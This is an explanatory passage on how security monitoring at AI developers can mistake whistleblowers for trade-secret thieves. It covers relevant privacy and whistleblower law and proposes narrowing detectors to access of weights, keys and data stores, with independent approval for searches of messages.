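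Whistleblowers are at particular risk because their activity can resemble theft. An employee who collects evidence of a safety problem may open unfamiliar files and send copies to a personal account. Linwei Ding also sent files to a personal account in the Google trade-secret theft case. An anomaly detector should flag both kinds of activity, and telemetry alone may not distinguish them. The resulting investigation could expose a lawful report before it reaches the authorities.

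Laws differ in how much they limit such monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages on a work chat account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring. US law generally gives employers more freedom to monitor company accounts, although New York requires them to give written notice. A California law passed in 2025 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report certain serious dangers.

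A company can reduce the risk by using its detectors to monitor access to weights, keys and data stores, not the content of messages. When an investigation does require someone's messages, a person outside the security team should approve the search, and the system should log it. These steps will slow some investigations of real thieves. But Google discovered Ding's earlier uploads because of a tip, and employees who think software reads everything they write may be less willing to report what they know.
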